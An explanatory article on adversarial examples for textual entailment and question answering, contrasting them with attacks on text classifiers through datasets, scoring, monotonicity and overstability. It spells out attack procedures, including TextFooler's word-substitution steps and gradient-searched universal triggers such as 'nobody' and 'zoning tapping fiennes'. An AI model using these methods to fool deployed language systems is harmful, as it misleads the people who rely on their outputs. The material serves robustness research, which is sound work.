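# Adversarial examples for textual entailment and question answering, and how they differ from attacks on text classifiers

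## What do entailment and question answering ask of a system, and what is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered so that a machine learning system gets it wrong, although the correct answer stays clear to a human. Researchers first described such inputs in image recognition and then looked for them in language systems. Much of the language work concerns text classifiers, which read one text and assign it to a category. Textual entailment and question answering instead require a system to relate two texts to each other. Changing a single word in either text may reverse the correct answer, even though adding a whole sentence may not affect it.

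### The three tasks

The usual example of text classification is sentiment analysis, in which a system labels a review as positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a negative example from a collection of film reviews: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

Textual entailment, or natural language inference (NLI), is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define the three usual labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false or inappropriate, and neutral if neither condition holds. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated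 corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to the people who wrote their data with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and one hypothesis for each label:

| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The premise leaves the dogs' age and the stick open. |
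| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Textual entailment rests on everyday assumptions. One is that both sentences describe the same event, which matters for any attack that swaps words. Bowman and colleagues compare "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they report the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may report different events. The researchers addressed this by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photograph. People still disagree about some pairs. Five annotators judged each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three chose the same label in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. The correct answer for a fair number of pairs was therefore open to some dispute even before any alteration, which makes it harder to show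 that a system has erred on an altered copy.

That dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs, nearly all with photo captions as premises. The Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) of Williams and colleagues has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder dataset of the same name (ANLI), which has about 169,000 pairs. People wrote its test hypotheses to fool strong models of the day.

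In extractive question answering, the system receives a passage and a question and must answer with a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. One passage in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes precipitation as a product of condensation that "falls under gravity". The correct answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the span "gravity". A reader has to find the right place in the passage and see that "under" introduces a cause there rather than a location.

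The standard version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), 1.1, contains nearly 108,000 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and every question has an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that this guarantee lets a system pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Their SQuAD 2.0 therefore adds 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage never names the treaty, so the system should abstain, but the name of the act is a plausible wrong answer. This makes question answering similar to entailment, since the system must judge whether the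 passage entails that a given span is the answer.

### How researchers score the answers

The measure for classification and entailment is accuracy, the share of inputs a system labels correctly. The three entailment labels are about equally common in SNLI, so random guessing scores roughly 33%.

Question answering needs something more forgiving, because two people may mark slightly different spans for the same answer. Researchers report two scores, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Take the reference answer "movement of the monsoon trough" and suppose that a system answers "monsoon trough". Exact match gives it nothing. For F1, the reference has four words once "the" drops out, and the system's answer has two:

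- Precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, is 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that the system found, is 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

A span that shares no words with the reference answer scores 0. If a question has several reference answers, the span gets the score of its best match. A system's F1 score is the average over all questions.

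Rajpurkar and colleagues cite this pair of phrases as typical of how human answers differ. When they scored one person's answers against other people's, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, so part of any system's lost score comes from wording rather than misreading. On the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. A program that always abstains therefore gets 48.9% F1 on the test set, so a score of 60% there is much less impressive than it looks.

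### Images: a change too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that made the network mislabel the image but was so slight that a viewer can hardly tell the two pictures apart. A good classifier would be expected to keep its label, because such a tiny change does not alter what the image shows. They searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) is a chosen wrong label, where x is the image as a list of pixel values and f(x) is the label the network gives it.

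Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a faster method. The gradient of the network's error shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value makes the error grow. Their method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, and J is the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an example in which such a change switches the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", with ε no larger than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

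Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change has a large effect because it adds up across the inputs. If one unit of the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then moving each input by ε in the right direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 the sum moves by about a thousand times m, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

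Because people can't see the change to an image, there is no need to ask whether the correct label has changed too, a question that recurs throughout the work on text. Image research has kept to this idea. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the original and altered pictures as seemingly identical to the human eye.

### Text: every edit is visible

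The hypotheses in SNLI average about eight words, so an attacker has only a handful of places to make changes instead of 150,000, and a reader can see each change. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, point out that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences and no gradient over a choice among separate words. Attackers can work around the missing gradient by computing one for a word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word, and then looking for a real word with a similar embedding.

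A deeper problem with distance is that a small edit can greatly change the meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can perceive every change to a text and that replacing one word can drastically alter its sense. Morris and colleagues give the example of "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which differs from Shakespeare's line by one word but proposes a very different comparison.

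One partial exception is the attack in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which can be imperceptible because it exploits the way computers encode characters. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the technique replaces letters with look-alike characters and inserts invisible ones, so that the system no longer recognises the words. The correct answer stays the same, but the system doesn't receive the sentence that the human reads, so its failure is poor evidence about how well it understands sentences.

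Everyone else needs another guarantee in place of invisibility, and most attacks on classifiers rely on sameness of meaning. Changing "film" to "films" in the review quoted earlier leaves it just as negative, yet Morris and colleagues found that this edit flips the prediction of a strong sentiment classifier. If the meaning stays the same, the correct answer nearly always does too. (They offer an odd exception: if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label.)

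A text can change in meaning without changing the answer to a particular question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) therefore set a looser condition than preserving meaning. The altered example must stay close to the original in some sense, and it must be valid, meaning that a human would judge its assigned answer correct. An attacker can therefore add a sentence about something else entirely. Such changes can reveal overstability, where the system fails to register a change of meaning, as well as oversensitivity, where the prediction changes although the correct answer has not.

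### Attacks and challenge sets

An attack in the strict sense is a search against a particular model. A program edits an input, runs the model on the result, keeps the edits that push the model towards an error, and repeats this until the prediction changes or it reaches a step limit. Xu and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Some black-box methods need the model's confidence in each possible answer, while others need only its final answer.

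*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for such experiments, shows how to read the results. Its example uses a sentiment classifier and 200 film reviews. The classifier gets 157 of them right, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeds on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That leaves 29 of the 200 reviews correctly classified, so the accuracy under attack is 14.5%. The success rate and the accuracy under attack both depend on how long the attacker searches and which edits the attacker permits, so they allow a fair comparison between two models only if these conditions are the same for both.

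A challenge set is a collection of test items that researchers write or generate, without any search, to check for one suspected weakness, such as overlooking negation. Every model is tested on the same items. Belinkov and Glass trace the practice back to the 1990s. They report that the sets range from a few hundred handwritten examples to more than a million generated ones, and that entailment and machine translation are by far the most common targets.

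Searches and challenge sets support different conclusions. A valid adversarial example found by search shows that the model fails on an input close to one it handled correctly, but a collection of such errors may have no common cause. A low score on a challenge set points to a particular fault if the model handles ordinary items of similar difficulty, but the set cannot reveal faults that nobody suspected. ANLI falls between the two, since people searched for errors of particular models and the results became a fixed test set.

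### Three generations of systems

Three generations of systems were tested between 2017 and 2026. The first were neural networks trained on a single dataset, which used attention, a mechanism for weighing each word of one text against the words of the other. They include ESIM, for entailment, and BiDAF and Match-LSTM, for question answering. Their skill depended heavily on their training data. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MNLI. Next came fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn first from large amounts of ordinary text and then from the labelled examples of one task. Nie and colleagues report 92.6% on SNLI and nearly 91% on MNLI for a RoBERTa model trained on both. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that in the same period the best systems passed the human F1 score on SQuAD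 1.1, in September 2018, and on SQuAD 2.0, in March 2019, so ordinary test scores could no longer separate them from human readers. The latest generation consists of large language models, which take the task as a written instruction, the prompt, and write out an answer without being trained on the dataset for that task. Their developers seldom publish the full training text, so it may already include a well-known test passage. Outsiders can usually attack the strongest of these models only as black boxes.

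## Which changes to the input should change the answer?

Nobody can tell whether a system has failed on an altered text without knowing the correct answer to that text. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let O(x) be the correct answer, which in practice means the one a careful human reader would give. Take an input that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and alter it to x′. The two failures named in the previous section then have exact definitions:

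- **Oversensitivity:** O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes.
- **Overstability:** O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The correct answer changes and the model's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Most earlier work had looked for oversensitivity. They showed that they could also replace an image's visible content with that of an entirely different image without changing the network's output at all.

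Jacobsen and colleagues point out that whether an error counts as oversensitivity or overstability depends on the starting point. Suppose a sentiment classifier wrongly labels "The film is never dull" as negative. The error is oversensitivity if the attacker started from "The film is always fun", which the classifier correctly calls positive, and overstability if the attacker started from "The film is dull", which it correctly calls negative.

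With more than two possible answers, the correct answer and the model's answer may both change, but to different answers. Neither definition covers this case, which matters most in question answering, where a system can always pick another wrong span.

### Why guarding against one failure can worsen the other

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add to both definitions the condition that x′ must lie within a small distance ε of x. Without that limit, any ordinary error would count as overstability. For example, if a classifier mistakes a picture of a 3 for an 8, an attacker could start from any correctly labelled 8 and replace it with that picture.

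The standard defence against oversensitivity trains a model to give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of each training example. Tramèr and colleagues show that this goes wrong when distance and correct answer are out of step. Suppose that distance is the number of words that differ, and compare three questions about a passage on Nikola Tesla's move to Prague:

- "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is the original question.
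- "What city did Edison move to in 1880?" differs by one word, and the passage does not answer it.
- "To which city did Tesla relocate in 1880?" differs by several words and has the same answer as the original.

A defence wide enough to cover the paraphrase also covers the question about Edison, so it trains the model to answer "Prague" to that question too. If the defence is narrowed to exclude one-word changes, the paraphrase is left unprotected and the model may be oversensitive to it. A better measure of distance would place every paraphrase closer to the original than any question with a different answer. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure for all inputs is as hard as solving the task itself, since anyone who had it could label a new input by looking up the nearest labelled example.

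They tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and a panel of people labelled the results. The model agreed with the panel on only 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer, and for most of these images the correct answer had changed. On images that a program had altered and that people judged to show a new digit, an undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, while five defended networks matched them between 8% and 27% of the time.

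Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern in entailment. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms, a defence against oversensitivity. For BERT, the defence lowered the success rate of a synonym attack from 37% to 11%, but an attack that replaced one word with its opposite succeeded 63% of the time, up from 57%. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10%, and the opposite-word attack's rose from 56% to 67%. In one example, the premise and the hypothesis both concern employers who still drive. When "employers" was changed to "employee" in the hypothesis, BERT remained 99.5% confident of entailment.

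Some of that rise may be harmless, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues themselves give the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which still supports a hypothesis about outdoor activities if the weather is changed to bad. A model that keeps its answer after that change is right, but it is counted as fooled.

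Training on both kinds of swap can avoid this trade-off. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT to represent synonym-swapped sentences as close to the original and opposite-swapped sentences as far from it. Both attacks then succeeded less often than after normal training, at about 34% for opposites and 26% for synonyms. The synonym attack still succeeded more often than it did against the one-sided defence.

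### Names and places in one text or two

In sentiment analysis, most names, places and topics can change without affecting the label. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* as part of CheckList, their method for checking language systems one skill at a time. They replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for example Cuba with Canada, and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. Across five systems, three of them commercial, it changed in 6% to 21% of cases. The test needs no labelled data because it only compares a system's answers before and after the edit. Some place names do carry sentiment, however. If a review calls a film its director's Waterloo, replacing Waterloo with Vienna would remove the criticism.

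When the input has two texts, changing a name in only one of them can change the correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Changing a name in both questions should not change the answer, but the two models changed it in 12% and 9% of cases. Changing the name in only one question makes the questions different, yet the models still called them duplicates in 35% and 30% of cases. On this kind of edit, overstability was about three times as common as oversensitivity, so a test that only changed names in both questions would have missed the more common error.

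### Entailment has a direction

Two questions are duplicates in whichever order they come, but entailment runs one way. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, quote a definition from 2005 that calls it a "directional relationship": a human who reads the first text would typically infer that the second is "most likely true". "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse does not hold, as the animals may be horses. An attacker therefore can't exchange premise and hypothesis and expect the label to stay the same. (Contradiction is an exception, since two sentences that cannot both be true contradict each other in either order.)

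Renaming something consistently in both texts usually leaves the label unchanged. "Anna is in Prague" entails "Anna is in a city" and "Someone is in Prague", and both inferences still hold if Prague becomes Vienna throughout. The label changes only if it depends on knowledge about the name. "Anna is in Prague" also entails "Anna is in the Czech Republic", which no longer follows after the renaming.

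If only one of the texts changes, an entailment still holds when the premise becomes more specific or the hypothesis becomes less specific. For example, the premise "A dog is running through a field" entails the hypothesis "A dog is outdoors". Replacing "dog" with "animal" in the hypothesis makes it less specific, so it still follows. The same replacement in the premise breaks the entailment, because an animal in a field need not be a dog. It would not have done so if the hypothesis had been "Something is moving".

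Negation reverses the direction of entailment, because the more general word then makes the stronger statement. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, give the example that "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". If "not" is removed from both sentences, the one about flowers entails the one about plants.

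Linguists call this behaviour monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if putting a more general expression there gives a sentence that follows from the original. It is downward monotone if putting a more specific expression there does so. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list the directions for common English determiners, including these:

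| Determiner | The noun phrase it introduces | The rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| every, all | downward | upward |
| some, several | upward | upward |
| no, few | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| exactly three | neither | neither |

"Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket", because "person" can be replaced with a more specific term and "movie ticket" with a more general one. Like "every", words such as "without", "rarely" and "if" create downward positions, where a term can be made more specific. Two downward operators cancel out, so "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", which replaces "new workers" with a more general term.

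People do not always follow these rules when they label data. Yanaka and colleagues had workers rewrite part of a sentence to make it more specific, worked out the correct label by rule, and asked three other workers to judge each pair. All three agreed with the rule for only 3,354 of 15,339 pairs (22%), partly because some of the rewritten sentences were ungrammatical or odd. Yanaka and colleagues used only those 3,354 pairs. An attacker who relies on monotonicity to guarantee the correct answer also needs people to check the results.

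The systems of that time did not follow the rules either. Geiger and colleagues took sentences from SNLI, replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one, and used each pair of sentences in both orders, so half the labels were entailment and half neutral. BERT, trained on SNLI, got 94.4% of the pairs right when the noun was not under a "not", but only 2.2% when it was. Random guessing would have given 50%. This is a very pure case of overstability, because BERT evidently distinguished the more general noun from the more specific one but treated the negated sentences as if the "not" were absent.

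Geiger and colleagues trace the failure to the training data, since only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, with about 18,000 such examples, hardly helped. But BERT was capable of learning the rule. After further training on negated pairs with other nouns, it reached 90.0% on the negated test pairs and lost almost nothing on SNLI.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested language models on a simpler kind of negation, with statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" followed by a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The correct label is a small calculation:

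label = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if both sentences concern the same person, action and place, and 0 otherwise. The polarities p₁ and p₂ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. If the product m·p₁·p₂ is +1, the claim must be true; if it is −1, the claim must be false; and if it is 0, the claim is undecidable. Adding "not" to one sentence reverses the label, adding it to both doesn't change the label, and changing the place in one sentence makes the claim undecidable.

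Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, followed this rule almost perfectly. It was right 98.9% of the time when given three statements, only one of which was relevant to the claim. Four of the seven models of that size that Doan and colleagues tried scored below 60% on sentences about different events. The test sentences all follow one template and never replace a word with a more general one, so they cover only part of what Geiger and colleagues tested in BERT.

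### Added text can weaken an everyday inference

Adding a sentence to a premise only adds information, so in strict logic it can never undo an entailment. But annotators judge what is most likely true, and new information can change that. Rudinger and colleagues give the premise "The drinking glass fell", from which most people would infer that the glass broke. They would be much less sure if they learned that it fell onto a pile of laundry. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes a group of people sitting around a rectangular table who seem to be having a work meeting, an inference that no longer holds if they are toddlers. Replacing a word with a more specific one can have the same effect. A bird can presumably fly, but that inference fails if "bird" is replaced with "penguin".

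People can easily write sentences that weaken a hypothesis when added to its premise. Rudinger and colleagues had people write them for nearly 10,000 pairs from SNLI, and other people agreed that 77% of the sentences meant to weaken the hypothesis did so. Nearly all these pairs were originally labelled neutral, so the study does not show how often an added sentence would overturn an SNLI entailment. Still, an attacker who adds text to a premise cannot rely on logic alone to keep the label correct, and has to make sure that the new text has no bearing on the hypothesis.

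### In question answering, the answer follows the passage

In extractive question answering, the answer is itself part of the input, so it sometimes has to change along with it. The SQuAD passage about Tesla reports that two uncles helped him leave the town of Gospić for Prague in January 1880. If "Prague" becomes "Vienna" throughout, the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" must become "Vienna" too. This property is called equivariance. If s is the replacement, p the passage and q the question, then a reliable system satisfies

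f(s(p), q) = s(f(p, q))

Renaming the city in the passage before answering gives the same result as renaming it in the answer afterward. If the question mentions the city, s must be applied there too. The altered passage is historically false, and it still names Czech as a required subject at the university, but the task is to report what the passage supports.

A system that fails this test usually picks some other span rather than the old answer, because "Prague" no longer occurs in the passage. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, measured how often this happens by replacing the names of people, organisations and places in the passage, question and answer of existing test items. On SQuAD, BERT's exact match score fell only from 81.2% to 78.8% with other real names. On TriviaQA, another question answering dataset, it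 fell from 73.4% to 50.4%. Replacing place names caused the largest fall on TriviaQA, from 76.4% to 40.1%.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the difference. People marked the SQuAD answers in passages that contain the evidence. TriviaQA matched questions to web pages automatically, and a page may mention the answer without supporting it. A system trained on such pages can learn to pick names it associates with the question instead of looking for evidence. The renaming procedure also made mistakes, substituting names correctly in 87% to 97% of the TriviaQA cases checked by hand, depending on the type of name. These errors could explain much of the small drop on SQuAD, but not the loss of half the correct answers about places.

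Other changes to the input should not change the answer. One is adding a sentence that Jia and Liang call compatible, meaning that it does not contradict the correct answer. They contrast "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The two differ only in the name and one digit of the year, but if added to the passage about Prague, the first would conflict with the correct answer and the second would not.

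Changes to the question follow the same logic. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, use a short passage that names New York as the largest city in America since the 1790s and Philadelphia as the most populous in the 1780s. The original question is which city in America was the largest in the 1790s, and the answer is New York. Three edits have three different effects:

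- "1790s" becomes "the nineties of the 18th century". The question means the same, so the answer is still New York.
- "1790s" becomes "1780s". The answer is now Philadelphia.
- "America" becomes "Canada". The passage no longer answers the question, so the system should abstain.

### One replacement in all three tasks

The first text in each row below is "Anna loved her ten days in Prague", used as a review, a premise or a passage. The edit replaces Prague with Vienna.

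| Task | Second text | Where the edit occurs | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | none | the only text | positive | positive |
| Entailment | Anna visited Prague. | both texts | entailment | entailment |
| Entailment | Anna visited Prague. | hypothesis only | entailment | contradiction or neutral |
| Entailment | Anna visited a city. | premise only | entailment | entailment |
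| Question answering | Which city did Anna visit? | passage only | Prague | Vienna |
| Question answering | How many days did Anna spend in Prague? | passage and question | ten | ten |
| Question answering | How many days did Anna spend in Prague? | question only | ten | none (unanswerable) |

The entry is "contradiction or neutral" because datasets label this change differently. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, so a visit to Prague contradicts a visit to Vienna. Doan and colleagues treat a changed place as a different event, which the first sentence doesn't describe, so the label is neutral. An attacker who applied one convention to a system trained on the other would report correct answers as errors.

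### Why similar words are not safe replacements

An attacker who replaces words automatically needs an approximate test of whether two words mean the same thing. Attacks on classifiers, including the widely used TextFooler, often treat the words whose embeddings, or word vectors, are nearest to the original word's as its synonyms.

The distance between two word vectors is a poor guide to whether the words mean the same thing, because standard vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that in GloVe, a standard set of vectors, the closest word to "east" was "west" and the closest to "British" was "American". The five closest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Counter-fitting pushes the vectors of known opposites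 apart and pulls those of known synonyms together, while otherwise disturbing the neighbourhoods as little as possible. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", but those of "British" still included "London" and "BBC".

TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues both use counter-fitted vectors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to classify each word's 30 nearest neighbours in these vectors. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. None were opposites, which counter-fitting is meant to exclude. About 27 were neither synonyms nor opposites nor other forms of the same word. WordNet's lists of synonyms are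 strict, so some of those 27 may be usable, but Chiang and Lee found most of them unrelated to the original word.

In text classification, the correct label often stays the same when a word is replaced with a loosely related one. A film review is just as favourable if it praises an American comedy instead of a British one. In textual entailment, making the same swap in only one of the two texts may turn entailment into contradiction.

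Better vectors would not solve this, because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. Mrkšić and colleagues define it as

d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v)

where cos(u, v) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v. "Dog" is therefore exactly as far from "animal" as "animal" is from "dog". Yet the effect on entailment depends on which word replaces which, in which of the two texts, and whether a "not" precedes it. Any cut-off that lets the safe replacements through lets the harmful ones through as well. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) describes a way to build direction into the vectors, with ordered training pairs such as (fish, animal). Even such vectors describe only the two words, so the attacker would still have to work out the effect of their position in the sentence.

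Jia and Liang use the same closeness between word vectors for the opposite purpose. Their AddSent attack requires sentences that resemble the question but do not answer it, so it replaces names with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, such as ABC with NBC, because this changes the meaning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that closeness also misleads question answering systems. "America" and "Canada" have similar vectors, so replacing one with the other barely changes the system's representation of the question, and the system repeats its old answer. The system represents "1790s" and "the nineties of the 18th century" very differently, so swapping them may change an answer that should stay the same.

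## What happens when the same kind of attack is run on all three tasks?

Studies that run one attack on several tasks tend to report a success rate for each and treat the rates as comparable, but an edit that is harmless in one task may change the correct answer in another. Most of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and attacked attention networks or fine-tuned encoders, so their scores are out of date. The studies still help to compare the tasks, because the attack method stays much the same across them.

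### TextFooler: replacing words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ran TextFooler on five classification datasets and on SNLI and MNLI. It is a black-box attack that needs the model's confidence in each label. The program works in four steps:

1. It ranks the words by their effect on the prediction. To do so, it deletes each word w from the text X in turn and computes I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the model's confidence in the correct label. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then skips function words such as "the" and "when".
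2. It takes the most important word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, each with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the original word.
3. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining one into the text and compares the new text with the old using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. If the two vectors differ too much, it discards that neighbour as well.
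4. It runs the model on the versions that are left. If any of them changes the prediction, the program keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

These are some of the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Task | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
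| MR | short film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| AG's News | news topics | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | entailment | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MNLI | entailment | 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

Entailment seems to be the easiest of the three tasks to attack. On SNLI, the attack program changed one or two words on average and ran the model about 60 times per example, compared with more than 1,100 times for a long review.

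Eight words is the length of the hypothesis, which is the only part that changes in the SNLI examples that Jin and colleagues print. In one example, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. The program changed the hypothesis from "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT changed its label. This is a real error because the two hypotheses mean the same thing. But Jin and colleagues warn that other swaps change the correct answer. A premise about a kid in a red hat who is running entails "A kid is running" but not "a girl is running". A model that switches its label to neutral after that swap is correct, but it is still scored as fooled.

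The filter in step 3 should catch such cases, but it hardly worked on entailment, the task where a single word matters most. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on the short reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They explain that the sentence encoder is less sensitive to meaning changes in short sentences.

They also found that examples made to fool one model fooled other models more often on SNLI than on IMDB. The other models still labelled 75% to 90% of the IMDB examples correctly, but only 49% to 68% of the SNLI examples. This may mean that entailment models share more weaknesses. We would also expect this result if the attack had changed the correct label of some SNLI examples, because a competent model would then give the new label and be marked wrong.

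Two people judged each of 100 altered reviews and 100 altered SNLI pairs. Their labels matched those for the original text in 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Some of that difference probably comes from the usual disagreement about entailment labels.

Some word-replacing attacks succeed less often on entailment than on sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues report that the earlier synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but only 70% of SNLI pairs. Against the same models, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews and 95.8% of the pairs.

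### Universal triggers: one string for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied one method to sentiment, entailment and question answering. They looked for a trigger, a short string of words that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong output when placed in front of any input. The best trigger t minimises the average

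E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

over the inputs x in a dataset. Here ỹ is the chosen wrong output, f(t; x) is the model's output for the trigger followed by the input, and L measures how far that output is from ỹ.

The search is white-box. It starts with a trigger such as "the the the" and computes the gradient g of L with respect to each trigger word's embedding e, averaged over a batch of inputs. For any other word with embedding e′, the product (e′ − e) · g estimates how much L would change if that word replaced the current one. The program picks the words with the lowest estimates, runs the model to check which of them lower L, and repeats this on new batches.

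For sentiment, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the front of positive reviews lowered an attention-free network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", lowered the network's accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. The attack was much less effective on contradictions, where the best trigger, "joyously", still left ESIM at 73.3%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the two texts share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because it can't share words with every premise.

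The attack on SQuAD put a trigger in front of the passage, made up of a chosen false answer such as "new york" and surrounding words found by search. BiDAF then gave exactly the chosen answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the trigger raised the "where" figure to 49.2%. When each question was cut down to its question word, the attack succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question. BiDAF had evidently learned to look for a place or a date in familiar contexts, and the rest of the question only partly protected it from the attack.

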